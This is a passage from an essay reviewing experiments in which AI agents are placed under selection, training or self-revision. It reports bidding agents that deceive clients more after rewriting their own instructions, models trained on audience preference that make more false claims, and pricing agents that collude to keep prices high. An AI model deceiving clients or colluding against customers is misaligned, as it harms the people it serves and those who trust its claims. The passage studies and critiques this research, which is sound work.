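The comparison of speeds probably makes agent-directed evolution look faster than it is, because every variant in the model moves towards the target, while real changes to software often make it worse. On the other hand, Lo and Zhao hold the systems' ability to learn and search constant, so they leave out the possibility that better systems also become better at improving themselves.

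### Quantities nobody has measured

Lo and Zhao say the chance of a shared failure is highly uncertain, because there is no record of events like those in their model of coexistence. The accuracy of people's help, the cost of alignment and AI systems' ability to restore themselves are also hard to estimate.

To see how much this matters, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose themselves. They counted how often selection favoured enough helpful copies to keep the human population from shrinking as AI systems became very numerous:

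| Assumptions | Combinations with enough helpful copies |
|---|---|
| Main ranges, with no rewards in ordinary times | 2.4% |
| The same, but helping costs less | 20.1% |
| The same as the main case, but with rewards worth 20% of a copy's growth | 36.4% |
| No rewards, but four more favourable ranges at once | 99.7% |

Nobody knows which ranges are realistic, so these figures are not probabilities of human survival. They also depend on the assumption that every unhelpful copy harms people. If an unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least a third of copies have to be helpful. If unhelpful copies ignored people, there would be no minimum.

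The most important unknown in Harris's model is how much deception adds to a system's fitness. A developer could estimate this by running a controlled trial of honest and misleading versions of a system with similar users, and comparing how often they keep and recommend each version. The trial would have to last long enough for users to discover the deception, because customers it attracts in the first week may leave by the end of the year.

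## Experiments that put software agents under selection

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer that ran short programs. He wrote one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into free memory. Tierra sometimes altered an instruction at random, and when memory ran low it deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying. They reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code, and they spread because they had about half as much code to copy. Ray called them parasites. Programs that resisted the parasites then became common, followed by others that took over the parasites' processing time, though Ray had designed none of these programs.

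Nobody scored Tierra's programs or chose which ones to copy, so Tierra was a small ecosystem scenario. The programs had no users, so we can learn little from them about which AI products would succeed in a market.

### Selection, training and self-revision

Recent experiments use language models instead of simple programs. Researchers often describe the results as evolution, but the word covers different processes:

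- In population selection, agents differ from one another, and successful ones leave more copies.
- In training, feedback changes the weights of a model.
- In self-revision, an agent looks back at its results and rewrites its own instructions.

Lewontin's conditions describe population selection. Training and self-revision instead change one model or agent over time, much as a garage owner might decide to become more lenient. An agent that revises itself can work out what will win, whereas selection can spread a trait without any agent knowing that it helps. A developer could stop self-revision by fixing every agent's instructions, but customers would still select among the agents.

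### A market for arithmetic

The arithmetic market described earlier, built by Pilgrim and colleagues, is a clear case of population selection. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents answered a question like (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The experiment removed any agent whose balance fell below zero and picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random. A language model then rewrote that survivor's instructions to create a new agent.

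Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the instructions knew the payment rules, so they could not plan around them.

Both markets were harsh on the original agents. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it lost an average of 215 units a round and could expect to last about five rounds. In the market that charged for text, breaking even meant using no more than 100 tokens per answer, and agents initially used about 309. These were the averages over ten runs of each condition:

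| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The condition without selection was a neutral control. In each round the experiment removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of other randomly chosen agents. The control was necessary because rewriting might change the agents even without selection. For example, a model asked to vary some instructions might tend to add advice about working carefully. In terms of the Price equation, the control estimates how much of the change is due to transmission.

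The control's rise from 38% to 67% was not statistically significant, but it was large, and ten runs may be too few to detect a real effect. If the rise was real, rewriting could account for up to half of the improvement in the market with fines. Its contribution was probably smaller, because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the control, and so did less rewriting. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the control.

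The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of selection. The market that charged for text and the control both replaced almost exactly two agents per round, but the market's final accuracy was 57 percentage points lower than the control's.

Accuracy fell in that market even though nothing rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy was a correlated trait. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were right more often. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the control, so it came from the way the model works and not from the market. Selection for short answers produced instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", and the agents stopped doing the steps they needed to get the sums right.

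Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time, so the result is more relevant to work that nobody checks, such as summaries of documents that no one rereads, where the operator sees the computing bill but not the mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with both fines and charges. If both applied at the prices they used, the average final agent from the market with fines would lose 373 units a round, and the average from the market with charges would lose 510, so selection would probably favour accuracy again. Correlated traits are most dangerous when there is no penalty for the one that gets worse.

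### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In another method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

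GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Contests won" is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Contests won | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
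| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric in election statements also increased, from 27% to 30% of messages for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

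The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from one training method and the rise from the other. For elections, it pairs one model's gain with the other model's harms. The percentages for harm are relative increases, so the 189% rise in disinformation amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred.

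The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

Choosing the better of two messages is a form of selection, but it acts on messages, not on competing AI systems. The closest real case is a developer that trains its model on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before GPT-4o became too flattering. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences and how much from training a model on its own writing.

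Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But none of them bought the watch case, so they never found out what it was made of. The study therefore measured customers' first choices but didn't test whether a seller would stay in business after returns and bad reviews.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied self-revision by making AI agents compete for invented contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had details of its own skills, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, had only the bidders' claims. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

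When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of turns that contained deception also rose, from 36–64% to 48–78%, depending on the model. GPT-5, for example, went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and from deceiving in 64% of its turns to 78%.

The bidders already told falsehoods in at least 84% of sessions before they rewrote their instructions. Self-revision made the deception worse, but we don't know how much the extra deception contributed to the extra wins, since the rewritten instructions may also have improved the bids in other ways.

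The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. A single rewrite by a single agent cannot show this. Testing it would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and seeing whether the honest ones spread.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise themselves towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after the honest revision, although about 40% of its turns still contained deception. Deceptive revisions worked better in nine new scenarios. Qwen won all the contracts in these scenarios after a deceptive revision and 67% after an honest one, a difference of about three contracts.

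The client never found out whether the winner could do the work, so the experiment resembles a one-off sale in which the buyer cannot check the seller's claims. Builders and consultants often depend on references and repeat business, so the same lies would cost them much more.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Two sellers who avoid undercutting each other are cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices as a result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that AI pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

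This required no selection or training. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) then tested whether revising the sellers' strategic advice would make collusion worse. Two sellers, both using GPT-5.2, received the same advice. After each round of simulated markets, another model read the sales records and rewrote the advice to increase the sellers' combined profit. This is close to self-revision, though a separate model did the rewriting.

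The sellers were colluding before any rewrites, and the rewrites made the collusion more stable. After three rewrites, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was significantly closer to what it would have been if a monopolist had set both prices. The new advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller and raising prices when the other seller did.

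The sellers shared one set of instructions, and a model rewrote them to benefit both, so this was not selection between rivals. A seller that undercut the other could not spread its strategy. The setting is realistic if competing shops buy their pricing software from the same company, but less so if each develops its own.

Collusion is easier to disrupt in some markets than in others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient agents raised prices, while short-sighted ones lowered them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies. A warning in the instructions reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Prices fell close to that level when sellers expected to pay damages, and adding a new competitor had the largest effect. Changing the payoffs worked better than asking for restraint, as it did in the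 race between developers.

### An early experiment on cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied generosity in a population of LLM agents under selection. Twelve agents played a game in which anything one agent gave to another doubled in value. The six richest survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and they did five runs with each of three models, all now out of date.

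Cooperation increased in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It decreased slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Small initial differences may have had a large effect. In the three Claude runs where cooperation increased, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, while in the other two it gave 44% and 47%.

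Agents never met the same partner twice, so generosity could benefit the giver only through reputation. Since gifts doubled in value, indirect reciprocity required more than a 50% chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Agents easily met this condition because, after the first round, they always saw how much their partner had last given. Meeting it makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, which may be why the same rules led to such different results.

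It is unclear how much of the change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral control to measure this tendency. Their agents also knew that the best half would survive, so unlike the arithmetic agents, they could plan for selection.

When agents could punish a partner by spending their own resources to reduce the partner's, groups of Claude agents became richer on average, but groups of Gemini agents became poorer because they punished in 14% of encounters.

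### Agents that gain while their groups lose

Selection within groups and selection between them can favour different AI models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. In a game where contributions to a common fund were doubled and shared among all players, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20.

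The models then played in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. But the more o1 agents a group had, the less the group earned. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

The reasoning model, o1, gained individually while its groups lost. The experiment compared fixed models and involved no selection, but it suggests that o1 would tend to take over if a company repeatedly replaced the lowest earner in each mixed group with a copy of the highest earner. It also suggests that the company would end up with GPT-4o if it instead copied the highest-earning groups as a whole.

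Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 of 100 trials without extended reasoning and still did in 93 with it, so we should not conclude that reasoning always makes models selfish. All these models are old, and newer ones could behave differently.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models. Six players began with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, the players risked losing everything they had kept. Most models contributed about a fair share, 20 units, whether the risk was high or low. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing only lost them units.

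One of them, Qwen3-235B, usually contributed 2 units in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and a sixth contributes 18, so the group misses its target by 2 units. If the risk is 90%, the player who stopped early can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each. Had it contributed the last 2 units, all six would have kept 20. Stopping early leaves every player much worse off, but the one who stopped still does slightly better than the others.

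Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which models would spread if agents copied higher earners, but the models did not actually reproduce. If the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best. Under this selection, groups facing a 90% risk reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share.

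A larger population changes the result partly because agents from failed groups also compete with agents from successful ones, so being slightly ahead of five ruined partners is no longer enough to be selected. Under Hamilton's rule, an agent's relatedness to randomly chosen partners is −1/5 in a population of six, since it can't be its own partner, but only −1/29 in a population of 30. Harming partners to get ahead of them therefore gives an agent much less advantage in the larger population. In a market with very few competitors, however, an AI agent may gain from damaging its rivals even if it also damages itself.

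### Whether small groups protect cooperation

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copied the AI assistants of users with higher payoffs. Three language models had written the assistants' strategies in advance, half under instructions to be altruistic or similar, which the researchers call "collective", and half under instructions to be selfish. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64.

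In the public goods game, contributions doubled and everyone in the group shared them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed. In the common resource game, players harvested something that regrew, such as a forest. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
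|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible total payoff, to 100%, the best. Without selection, random changes would keep the share of collective users at about 50% on average. In small groups, selection therefore also worked against them in every game except the common resource game, but much less strongly than in large groups.

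Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why collective users did better in groups of four. Small random groups differ more from one another, so some consist entirely of cooperators and earn high payoffs. But group selection cannot fully explain the result in the public goods game. A contributor gives up 1 unit to create 2 units of benefit, so altruism would spread only if more than 50% of the variance were between groups. With random groups of four, the between-group share is about 25%.

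Reciprocity probably also helped. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and many strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round. A selfish player in a group of four could therefore lose its partners' help, whereas in a group of 64, one player's choice has little effect on what the others do.

The groups in this simulation broke up after each game, and users copied individuals from the whole population. The groups were trait groups in Wilson's sense, not lasting groups that compete as units and multiply or replace one another.

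At least one experiment with language models has tested the selection of whole groups. Luis Celiktemel and his co-authors describe it in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, instructions became uncooperative when they evolved under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection. This agrees with the experiments on hens and beetles, in which selecting whole groups also changed how their members treated one another.

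How often markets select AI agents in groups depends on how people buy them. A company selects within groups if it hires each agent separately and rewards the one with the best individual results, but between groups if it buys a complete team and judges the team's work. Selection within a team has no variation to act on if the team consists of identical copies of one agent. Such a team may cooperate very well, but if its job is to set prices for competing shops, that cooperation would leave customers worse off.
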